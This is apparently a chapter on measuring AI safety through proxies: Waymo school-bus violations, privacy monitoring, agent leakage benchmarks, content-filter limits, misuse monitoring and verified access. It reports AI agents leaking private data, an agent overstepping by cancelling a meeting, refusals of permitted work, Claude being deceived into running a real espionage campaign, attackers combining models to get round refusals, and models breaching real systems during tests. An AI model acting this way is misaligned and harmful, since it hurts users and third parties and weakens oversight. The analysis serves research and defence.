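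Waymo's own monitoring found the first known violation, on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

Cameras on the school buses photograph vehicles that pass while the stop arms are out, which provides a measurement that does not depend on a car's sensors or software. In a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, the city's school district, Austin ISD (2025), counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. One car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

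The district asked Waymo to stop operating during school travel times. Topka (2025), who directs the defects office at the road-safety regulator NHTSA, then asked the company whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to a recall but would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles and required no further work because all of them already had the November update. Some of the five later violations may have involved cars that had not yet received it. But Waymo says every affected car had the fix by January 2026, so a delayed update cannot explain that month's violations.

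*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one of these. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus picking up students. The bus had its red lights on and both stop arms out, and the weather was clear. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus.

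A person gave the wrong answer even though the evidence was present in the street. The NTSB has not yet explained why. If the assistant had only a poor image, that person may not have been able to see the evidence.

Both federal investigations were still open in November 2026. NHTSA had replaced its first inquiry with a recall query, a review of whether a recall worked. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. NHTSA has not yet established whether the fix was inadequate or the later incidents had another cause. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Waymo has said it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted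 Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

### What a human answer is worth

An agent can get a fact it lacks by asking a person, but only if it can wait safely for the reply. The Waymo car could do so because it had already stopped. The remaining question was how much weight to give the reply.

An answer is an observation with an error rate, like a reading from the rover's terrain sensor. Suppose the car's own sensors make it 90% likely that the bus's signals are active, and remote assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

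$$\frac{0.9\times0.05}{0.9\times0.05+0.1\times0.95}\approx 0.32 .$$

If passing an active bus is 100 times as bad as waiting another minute, driving on is 32 times as bad as waiting in expectation. Even if a second assistant, whose errors were independent of the first's, also said "No", there would be a 2.4% probability that the bus was active, and waiting would still be better. These figures are invented, but they show why a car should not treat one reply as permission to go when its own evidence suggests that the bus is active.

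An assistant who sees only the car's own video can correct the software's mistakes but cannot see past a blocked camera, so their answer is not an independent measurement. A radio signal sent by the bus when its stop arms extend would be closer to one, much as ADS-B is for aircraft.

The agent also has to ask someone who knows the answer. In one ClashBench run, an agent cancelled a team's regular meeting to free a room for its user. Xie and colleagues recommend leaving such decisions to the user, but the user may know no better than the agent whether the team can move its meeting, so the team would be a better source. The agent cannot ask a child behind a bus or a person under a car, so the system needs a default that is safe without an answer.

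### How a good average can hide a specific breach

Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That period includes the autumn and winter of the school-bus violations, but they did not worsen the figure because it counts only injury crashes and Waymo linked no collisions to the software fault.

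Dangerous behavior can continue for a long time before it affects a count of injuries. Suppose one illegal pass in 10,000 injures a child. At that rate, there is a 99.75% chance that the 25 passes recorded by schools in Austin and Atlanta would injure nobody. Even an injury would barely change the comparison with human drivers. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 180, one more Waymo crash would lower the improvement from 82% to 81.9%.

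Comparing the cars with human drivers can also make a violation look normal. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the bus, as the Waymo car did. But a software fault can affect a whole fleet at once, and 3,067 cars had the faulty release.

The rate of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus could expose this fault. Almost all of the 270 million miles were driven with no such bus in sight. Outsiders cannot calculate that rate because no one has published the number of encounters and, as Bot Mutiny notes, the total number of incidents is confidential in NHTSA's summary.

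## Protect privacy when no single output shows a breach

A privacy breach may not show in any single output. Suppose a messaging app must keep its user's address book secret, and an engineer sees it send the number 212 to a server. The number could be a software version or a count of the user's contacts. To find out, the engineer can run the app again with an empty address book and everything else unchanged. If the app now sends 0, the number depends on the contacts.

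*Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) uses an address book to illustrate *noninterference*, the requirement that secret inputs not affect what outsiders observe. Goguen and Meseguer defined noninterference for computers whose users hold different clearances. Under their definition, deleting every command from high-clearance users must not change what low-clearance users observe.

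### Requirements on more than one run

Some requirements apply to each run separately, such as never writing to the network after reading a file. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call these trace properties. A *hyperproperty* is a requirement on the whole set of runs a system can produce. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs are possible.

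Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that can choose to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the program meets a policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If a programmer changes it to always output the secret bit, it leaks the secret, but every run of the new version could also have come from the old one. A monitor that checks runs one at a time therefore cannot catch the leak if it accepts every run of the old version.

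What a monitor can prove depends on the form of the requirement. The table covers a monitor that observes the system's runs and has no other information about the system.

| Requirement | Example | Can it prove a breach? | Can it prove compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run is safe | No network write after reading a file | Yes, from one run | No |
| Every pair of runs agrees | Equal public inputs give equal public outputs | Yes, from two runs | No |
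| Every run has a matching run | Opacity, explained below | No | No |

The monitor cannot prove compliance with the first two kinds of requirement because the next run might always be the first breach. For a large class of requirements of the third kind, *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) proves that a monitor can never establish either a breach or compliance, because a missing match might turn up in the next run, and that run might lack a match of its own. Finkbeiner and colleagues point out that a verdict becomes possible if the number of runs has a known limit, since the monitor can wait for the last one.

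### A breach that no monitor can flag

Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) use *initial-state opacity* to illustrate the problem in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*. Some runs start in a secret state and others in a public one. Opacity requires every run to look, from outside, like some run that started in a public state.

Imagine a hospital robot that delivers medicine from either the main pharmacy or a psychiatric ward. Visitors see only which corridors it uses, and they must not learn that a trip started at the ward. One day the robot leaves the ward and goes east, east and north. If no trip from the pharmacy can ever take that route, a visitor who knows the robot's possible routes can tell that it came from the ward. But a monitor cannot report a breach even after watching 10,000 pharmacy trips take other routes, because the next pharmacy trip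 might take the robot's route that day.

The monitor needs knowledge of the system to reach a verdict. Chalupa and colleagues give it a *generator*, a function that constructs runs for comparison. For the hospital robot, the generator would list every route that could start at the pharmacy. If none matches, the breach is certain. The list may include routes the robot never takes, although these can hide a breach. It must not omit a real route, because the monitor might then raise a false alarm.

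Generating runs also helps a monitor check requirements that it could check by waiting for more real runs. In one experiment by Chalupa and colleagues, a simulated robot crossed a 10 × 10 grid to a secret target. Its public instructions listed areas it had to pass through, and an observer could see only which area it was in. The monitor looked for two trips with the same instructions but different sequences of areas, which would show that the route depended on the target. When the monitor could generate trips, it typically found the leak after watching one or two real ones. Without generated trips, it could need hundreds of real ones, often reached the limit of 2,048 without finding the leak, and never found it when the instructions listed more than nine areas.

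A designer should therefore create the second run, for instance by replaying a request with a different secret. The language models in Xu's test could not compare two runs because they had only one transcript.

### Anonymised data can pass every check

Organisations that publish data often check only the file they are about to release. They may check that it contains no names, or that it satisfies *k-anonymity*, which requires at least $k$ people in the file to share each combination of identifying details, such as age group and district.

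Suppose a hospital's file contains exactly five patients in their forties from one district, so these patients pass the check for $k=5$. If all five have epilepsy, a neighbour who knows that one of them attended the hospital learns that patient's diagnosis without knowing which row is theirs. If the five diagnoses differ, a second file can still reveal the diagnosis. A clinic might publish its own file, which also passes, and the neighbour may know that the patient attended both places. If epilepsy is the only diagnosis that appears in both groups of five, the neighbour learns that the patient has epilepsy.

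Adding small errors to published numbers does not solve the problem either. *Lecture 2*, a set of course slides on privacy, presents a result by Dinur and Nissim. Suppose a database records whether each of $n$ patients has a certain condition. It will say how many patients in any chosen group have it, with an error of at most $E$. An attacker can reconstruct the records as follows:

1. Ask about every possible group of patients.
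2. Consider every possible database, and discard those that disagree with any answer by more than $E$. The real database always survives.
3. Pick any survivor.

Suppose $m$ patients have the condition but do not have it in the chosen survivor. For that group, the true count is $m$ and the survivor's count is 0. Both counts are within $E$ of the same published answer, so $m$ is at most $2E$. By the same argument, at most $2E$ patients have the opposite mistake, so the attacker is wrong about at most $4E$ patients.

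With 1,000 patients and errors of up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 right. An answer about a single patient could be off by 10, so it is almost useless on its own, but all the answers together reveal nearly the whole database. This version of the attack is only theoretical because nobody could ask all $2^{1000}$ questions. But it shows that an error limit on each answer cannot protect patients if the number of questions is unlimited.

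### Put the guarantee on the mechanism

*Differential privacy* is a guarantee about the procedure that produces the outputs. Let $M$ be the procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two databases that differ only in one person's data. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outputs $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

If $\varepsilon=0$, one person's data have no influence on the probability of any output. A larger $\varepsilon$ allows more influence. Useful statistics require some influence, because an average that didn't depend on anyone's data would contain no information about the group.

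*Randomised response* is a simple example. A researcher asks whether people have taken an illegal drug in the past week. Each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they toss again and say "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. Someone who took the drug says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who did not says "yes" with probability 1/4. For either answer, the larger probability is 3 times the smaller, so $\varepsilon=\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

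Suppose the researcher thought there was a 10% chance that a particular person had taken the drug. After a "yes", the probability is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.75}{0.1\times0.75+0.9\times0.25}=0.25 .$$

The person can still plausibly deny taking the drug, and the survey can still estimate how many people took it. If a share $p$ of people took the drug, the expected share of "yes" answers is $1/4+p/2$, so 300 "yes" answers out of 1,000 give an estimate of 10%. The standard error is 2.9 percentage points, about three times as large as if everyone had told the truth.

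The total variation distance between the answer distributions of the two kinds of respondent is 0.5, so anyone who guesses a respondent's kind from one answer has error rates that add up to at least 0.5. A small distance makes danger harder for a monitor to detect, but here it protects the respondent's privacy.

Repeating a question weakens the protection. If someone says "yes" five times with fresh coin tosses, the ratio is $3^5=243$ and the researcher's 10% rises to 96%. The values of $\varepsilon$ add up, so a designer has to limit the total for all answers and stop asking when it reaches that limit. The designer must also count other data sets about the same people, such as the clinic's file.

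The definition in *Lecture 2* is looser because it adds a small number $\delta$ to the right-hand side. A procedure that publishes the complete record of one person, picked at random from a million, meets this definition with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta$ equal to one in a million. A designer should therefore keep $\delta$ far below one divided by the number of people.

Nobody can verify a privacy guarantee from one output, because a "yes" looks the same whether or not the respondent tossed a coin. An auditor has to examine the procedure or run it many times on two databases that differ only in one person's data. Suppose an output appears in 20% of runs with that person's data and 2% without it. The ratio is 10, so $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, and a vendor who claims an $\varepsilon$ of 1 is wrong. Such tests can refute a claim but not prove it, since another pair of databases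 might give a higher ratio.

NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is the agency's guidance on assessing such claims.

Differential privacy does not prevent harm from general findings. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can charge a smoker more whether or not that smoker took part. Differential privacy also does not suit messages about one person. A patient's test results have to reach the doctor without added noise, but sending the same message to the patient's employer would be a breach. The definition of differential privacy does not take the recipient into account, so it cannot distinguish the two.

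### When the recipient makes the difference

*Contextual integrity*, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, does take the recipient into account. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) summarises it as the view that information should flow according to the norms of the context in which someone shared it. Those norms cover the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it is passed on. For example, *Loose Lips* (2026) notes that a physician may appropriately receive medical data that a bank's loan officer should not.

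An assistant may observe little of this context. It can read the recipient's address without knowing who else reads that inbox, or read a note in the user's files without knowing that a friend shared the information in confidence. The hidden state therefore includes other people's relationships and promises. Even people who know all the facts may disagree about the norms.

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested assistants that remember facts about their users. They created 10 fictional people with an average of 147 facts and 45 tasks each, such as applying for a bank loan. GPT-5 labelled facts as necessary or inappropriate for each task while playing people with three different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels that all three agreed on. Another model checked which facts each message revealed. A fact counted as leaked if it appeared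 even once in a task where it was inappropriate. The table shows the results for four of the eight models after five attempts at each task.

| Model | Facts leaked | Necessary facts shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-4o leaked the least, but it also left out more than half of what the recipients needed. GPT-5 often chose the right subject but gave too much detail. In messages to a financial aid office, it shared 82% of the necessary financial facts but also leaked 14% of the unnecessary ones.

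GPT-5 had leaked only 0.1% of the facts after one task, so a reviewer who checked only that task would have found almost nothing wrong. After 40 tasks it had leaked 9.6%, and with five attempts at each task it leaked 25.1%. A fact with a 1% chance of appearing in each message has a 33% chance of appearing at least once in 40 messages. Newer tests show the same pattern. *AgentCIScope* (2026) found that repeating each task five times raised the leakage rate by 4 to 19 percentage points.

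Goel and Gurevych tested 15 agents that could read a user's messages, calendar, to-do list and other apps. Each of their 117 scenarios had a list of items that the agent's output must include and a list of items that it must leave out. The agents leaked in 67.9% of scenarios on average, and 12 of the 15 leaked in more than half. These rates are more useful for comparing agents than for estimating leaks in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for scenarios in which other agents leaked.

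| Agent | Included all required items | Leaked | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0% |

The agent that did best at the tasks also leaked the most. GPT-5.4 kept its leaks low partly by refusing some scenarios, and it leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted.

In a smaller test with working apps, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check the to-do list and send Nora the remaining items as a status update. The agent spent 13 steps switching between the list and Nora's messages, then at step 14 sent her all 12 items, including ones about a plumber, a vet and a dry cleaner. The run counted as a task success. The breach was found only because a judge compared the message with a separate list of items that should have been left out, and flagged four of them.

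Arguably, the agent did what the user literally asked. None of the items was an obvious secret, and whether Nora should see them depends on her relationship with the user. The agent could have asked before sending the message.

### Filters and better questions

A common proxy for privacy is a filter that removes personal data from outgoing messages. A filter for names or card numbers would probably not have stopped the item about the vet, and it would mostly cover the data that agents already protect best. *AgentCIScope* found that agents protect credit card numbers much better than a user's tastes and other contextual details.

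Goel and Gurevych tested a more capable filter, a language model that edited each draft without knowing the task. On the same three agents, they also tested an instruction to name the recipient, and what that person may appropriately receive, before writing. The filter reduced leaks from 37.7% to 10.2% of scenarios, but the share of outputs with all the required items fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. The instruction raised that share to 86.3% and reduced leaks among attempted tasks from 51.7% to 16.2%. Across all scenarios, leakage was 12.5–15.4% with this and two similar instructions, slightly higher than with the filter.

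*PrivacyFlow* (2026) builds the same idea into the agent's planning. Before acting, the agent considers who will receive the information and what they could infer from it. This reduced privacy failures at individual steps by 53–80%, but it also made the agents less useful, by an amount that varied between models. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that asking models to be careful about privacy made them share either everything or nothing. A specific question about the recipient may work better than a general warning, though the studies also used different models and tasks. Neither kind of prompt gives an agent information about a promise that nobody recorded.

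A model that passes privacy tests may fail them after an update. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that further training on harmless data can make a model worse at handling contextual privacy, so developers should repeat the tests after each change.

Tests that check only the text of replies can also miss leaks. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found that secrets can influence a model's ordinary replies even when it never states them. Such a model can pass a test of contextual integrity and still violate noninterference. A tester can look for this influence by replaying the same requests many times with different secrets and comparing the replies statistically.

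The most reliable protection is to keep unnecessary data away from the assistant, since its output cannot depend on a secret it never receives. This is close to the principle of *data minimisation* in the EU's data protection law, which Stucki and colleagues interpret as requiring software to collect and process only the data it actually uses. If Nora needs only the work items, the user's system can give the assistant a list without the vet.

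## Limit misuse that happens after the agent has answered

Withholding data from an assistant can stop it from leaking a secret, but a useful answer has to reach the person who asked for it. If that person later uses the answer to hurt someone, the assistant can't observe the harm. Developers therefore check the content of requests and answers as a proxy for the consequences.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from a programmer who will fix the flaws or from someone who plans to exploit them. If both type the same words, the total variation distance between their requests is 0, and nobody who reads only the request can do better than chance at telling the two people apart.

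The harm also depends on what else the person has and does. A list of flaws in a hospital's software may be useless to an attacker who cannot reach its network but dangerous to one who already has a stolen password. The hospital may also repair the flaws before anyone uses the list.

### What a content filter cannot guarantee

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines a filter as a rule that passes any text in a permitted set and replaces any other text, for instance with a refusal. The paper proves that filtering texts by their meaning has basic limits.

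Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible computer program, whether its behaviour is permissible. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers, but Glukhov and colleagues cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

A separate result covers texts of limited length. It assumes that the model follows instructions reliably and that a text is forbidden whenever it conveys forbidden content to the person who receives it. What a text conveys depends on what its reader already knows, and a filter that examines only the output does not have that information. Any text could be forbidden for some reader, so the only filters that fit this definition allow everything or nothing.

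Harmless texts can add up to a harmful whole, so judging texts by their exact wording does not solve the problem. A filter that checks each text separately cannot take the others into account. However, the person must already know how the parts fit together, and Glukhov and colleagues point out that someone with that knowledge may gain little from the model. A developer could avoid the problem by allowing only pre-approved requests and answers and checking every combination, but that might be infeasible, and the system would be little more than a lookup table.

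These results rule out a guarantee, but they do not measure how often a filter fails in ordinary use. They also do not cover methods that examine the model's internal activity, and the result about outputs does not apply to a filter that also considers the request. A filter can still stop many people who would otherwise misuse a model. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and add access controls and user monitoring.

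### Safe models in combination

Before releasing a model, developers often test whether people can misuse it. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows that testing each model separately can miss misuse that combines them. The paper considers a person with access to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that often does not. The person succeeds if some sequence of requests to the two models produces a harmful result. The capable model's safeguards work as intended, and it never produces anything harmful itself.

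One test used 300 tasks that asked for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model in the test, succeeded at none of them by itself. The table shows the weaker models' success rates, and the rates for each model alone come from the better of two methods.

| Weaker model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
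| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

Jones and colleagues generated the tasks with Claude 3 Opus itself and had GPT-4 judge the results, so the percentages are rough. These models are also far behind today's. But the argument does not depend on the exact figures. A test of Claude 3 Opus alone would have correctly shown that it refused, but not what someone could do with its help.

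The hidden state therefore includes every other model the person can use, and it changes whenever any company releases a new one. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing a model as long as it is in use.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, and the filter flags 99% of malicious requests and 0.1% of legitimate ones. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are malicious and the filter flags 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 legitimate requests, so the malicious share of flagged requests is

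$$\frac{99}{99+10{,}000}\approx 1\% .$$

For half of the flagged requests to be malicious, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.001%.

The rates in this example are already optimistic. The 1% miss rate and 0.1% false-alarm rate add up to 1.1%, which is possible only if the total variation distance between malicious and legitimate requests is at least 0.989. Requests that state a harmful purpose might be that easy to distinguish from legitimate ones, but requests to find vulnerabilities in code are not.

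A company's response to a flag should depend on the stakes. Blocking every flagged request turns away about 100 legitimate requests for each malicious one. This is worthwhile if answering a malicious request does more than 100 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one. Closing an account after a single flag would be wrong about 99 times in 100.

### Monitoring accounts over time

A company can get more evidence by counting each account's flags. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, whose requests look so ordinary that the filter flags only 5% of them. The filter also flags 0.1% of other users' requests. The table shows what happens if the company investigates every account that reaches a given number of flags within 100 requests.

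| Flags needed | Attackers investigated | Legitimate users investigated | Investigated accounts that belong to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 88% | 0.015% | 6% |
| 4 | 74% | 0.0004% | 67% |
| 5 | 56% | 0.000007% | 99% |

With a threshold of four flags, two thirds of the investigations are justified, although the filter misses 95% of the attacker's individual requests.

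This calculation assumes that false alarms are spread evenly over legitimate users. But a security professional may trigger the filter every day while doing honest work, so the investigations would fall mostly on defenders. An attacker who changes accounts would accumulate fewer flags on each one, and even a successful investigation may begin after the harm has occurred.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which evidence that built up over time revealed misuse of the company's Claude models. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and Claude treated real targets as part of an authorised test.

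Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity. At its peak, the campaign made several requests per second, and Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Over the ten days after detection, the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. The campaign targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

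Anthropic gives no start date, so the total length of the campaign is not public. It says the false story kept the operators undetected long enough to launch their attacks, so the monitoring limited the damage but did not prevent it. Afterwards, Anthropic improved its filters for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems that would give earlier warning.

### Limiting what is released

A developer can also withhold a dangerous capability from most users, which does not require judging anyone's purpose from a request. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding software flaws, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by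 the time the programme expanded. That figure is evidence of a large benefit to defenders, but it does not measure how many attacks the restriction prevented or how many flaws other defenders could have found with the same model.

OpenAI took a similar approach in September. It planned to release its Astra model broadly but reserved the strongest cyber capabilities for a limited group, according to Fried (2026) in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.

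The US government had imposed a much blunter restriction on 12 June, when a White House directive banned foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports frustration among companies that wanted to use such models to find and repair flaws. Two weeks later, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

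Nationality is easier to check than purpose but is a poor proxy for it. The ban excluded foreign defenders along with foreign attackers, and it did not exclude attackers who were US citizens.

### Verified access

The operators of the espionage campaign claimed to work for security firms, and a company can check such claims. Verified access programmes require users to prove who they are before they get help with sensitive work. The company can then consider a user's verified identity together with the content of the request.

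Suppose 95% of legitimate security professionals pass the check and 2% of attackers do. In the filter example, about 100 of the flagged requests were legitimate for each malicious one. If both groups apply for verification, the ratio among verified users rises to about 4,800 to one. The company can then answer many requests it would refuse from an unverified user. These figures are invented, and they assume the attackers who pass are no more likely than others to trigger the filter.

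OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. By April, it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, some of whom would receive GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less security work. OpenAI argues in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes further access tiers and a newer model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, in August.

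Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cyber work, while verified users get fewer blocks. The table summarises the conditions in *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target review time |
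|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware | Organisations and individuals | None by default | 2 days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks to test a system | Organisations | 75 | 2 weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None set |

Every tier prohibits activities such as extortion and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block some permitted work.

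A verified account can still be misused if someone steals its access key, because the thief gets whatever access the owner had. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole companies' access keys for AI services and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To limit this risk, the verification programme requires organisations to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 its lowest tier will no longer accept long-lived keys.

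A verified user may have harmful purposes as well as legitimate ones. One attacker in the same report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards for reporting flaws to two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. People who earn such rewards can apply for the lowest tier of verified access. Identity is therefore another proxy for intent, and a company still has to monitor what verified users do.

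The available results give little evidence of how much misuse these programmes prevent. Anthropic's report covers notable cases of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved its Fable or Mythos models. This is consistent with effective safeguards, but Mythos had few users for much of that time, and the report can include only misuse that Anthropic detected. A fair comparison would need the rate of misuse per user or request, and an independent measurement of how much misuse the monitors missed.

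### Objections to verified access

Verification requires people to give up some privacy. Anthropic asks individual applicants for government identification and may ask for a live selfie. It also requires data retention to monitor for misuse, but exempts some organisations. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes this as a trade in which specialists accept more surveillance in return for fewer filters. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Helton compares the programme to the identity checks that banks must make, and notes that people can no longer do offensive security research from an anonymous account.

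The rules also exclude some honest users. Independent researchers can get only Anthropic's lowest tier, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without recognised industry credentials needs, among other things, at least one year of business registration and two certified testers to reach the second tier. OpenAI required individual members to use a hardware-backed passkey by 1 September 2026 or lose their special access (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*). Approval can be quick, though. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon.

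Cost is another barrier. According to *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026), OpenAI offered $10 million in credits for defensive work in February and $1 billion in September, meant for defenders who could not afford access. Credits do not help someone who fails the identity or security requirements.

Strict controls may also push people towards systems that nobody monitors. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reports that some security researchers have switched from American models to open ones, including Chinese models, that they can run on their own computers. The company that set the controls then has no record of their work. If attackers switch too, the company will record less misuse even if the total has not changed.

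### Measuring what the answers make possible

A company can't observe what every user does after a conversation, but researchers can measure how much a model helps people in a controlled setting. The quantity of interest is the *uplift*,

$$\Pr(\text{success}\mid\text{access to the model})-\Pr(\text{success}\mid\text{no access}).$$

The second term matters because some people would succeed anyway, just as some heart patients in the CAST trial would have died without the drugs.

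*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had access to language models and the internet, and 76 had the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together modelled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

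Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. Chance could easily explain that difference. In cell culture, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, although the group with models succeeded about six days earlier on average.

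The language models did seem to help people get further. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of people completed the step in the group with models than in the group without. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, success on a typical task was estimated to be about 1.4 times as likely with the models. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit.

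The trial was too small to settle the question because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the 6.6% rate they observed without models, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a rough calculation, it would have needed about 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

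Even so, novices in the trial often could not turn the models' answers into successful laboratory work, although leading models had outperformed experts on written biology tests. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. A designer who relied on the written tests would probably have overestimated how much the models helped novices.

Hong and colleagues switched off the models' safety classifiers, so the result reflects how much the models could help without them. A third group with the classifiers on would have shown how much they reduce uplift. Participants could also use several models from three companies together, so the trial partly covered the problem of combined use that Jones and colleagues describe.

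Completing these tasks is still a proxy for the ability to cause harm. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and it did not require anyone to carry out the whole process. But real attackers might have more experience, more time or better tools. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The result also becomes outdated quickly. The participants worked from June to August 2025, and two new models came out during that time. By the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, companies had released stronger models. A trial this long can correct the assumptions behind a safety test, but a company that wants its results before a release would have to start months earlier and delay the release until the trial ends.

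## Act safely when the agent may be wrong about whether its targets are real

Before releasing a model, companies also test how well it can attack computers without human help. In an exercise called capture the flag, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find a piece of secret text. The break-in does no harm if the machine was built for the exercise, but it would if the machine belonged to someone else.

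According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the exercise machines connected to the internet, although the prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access.

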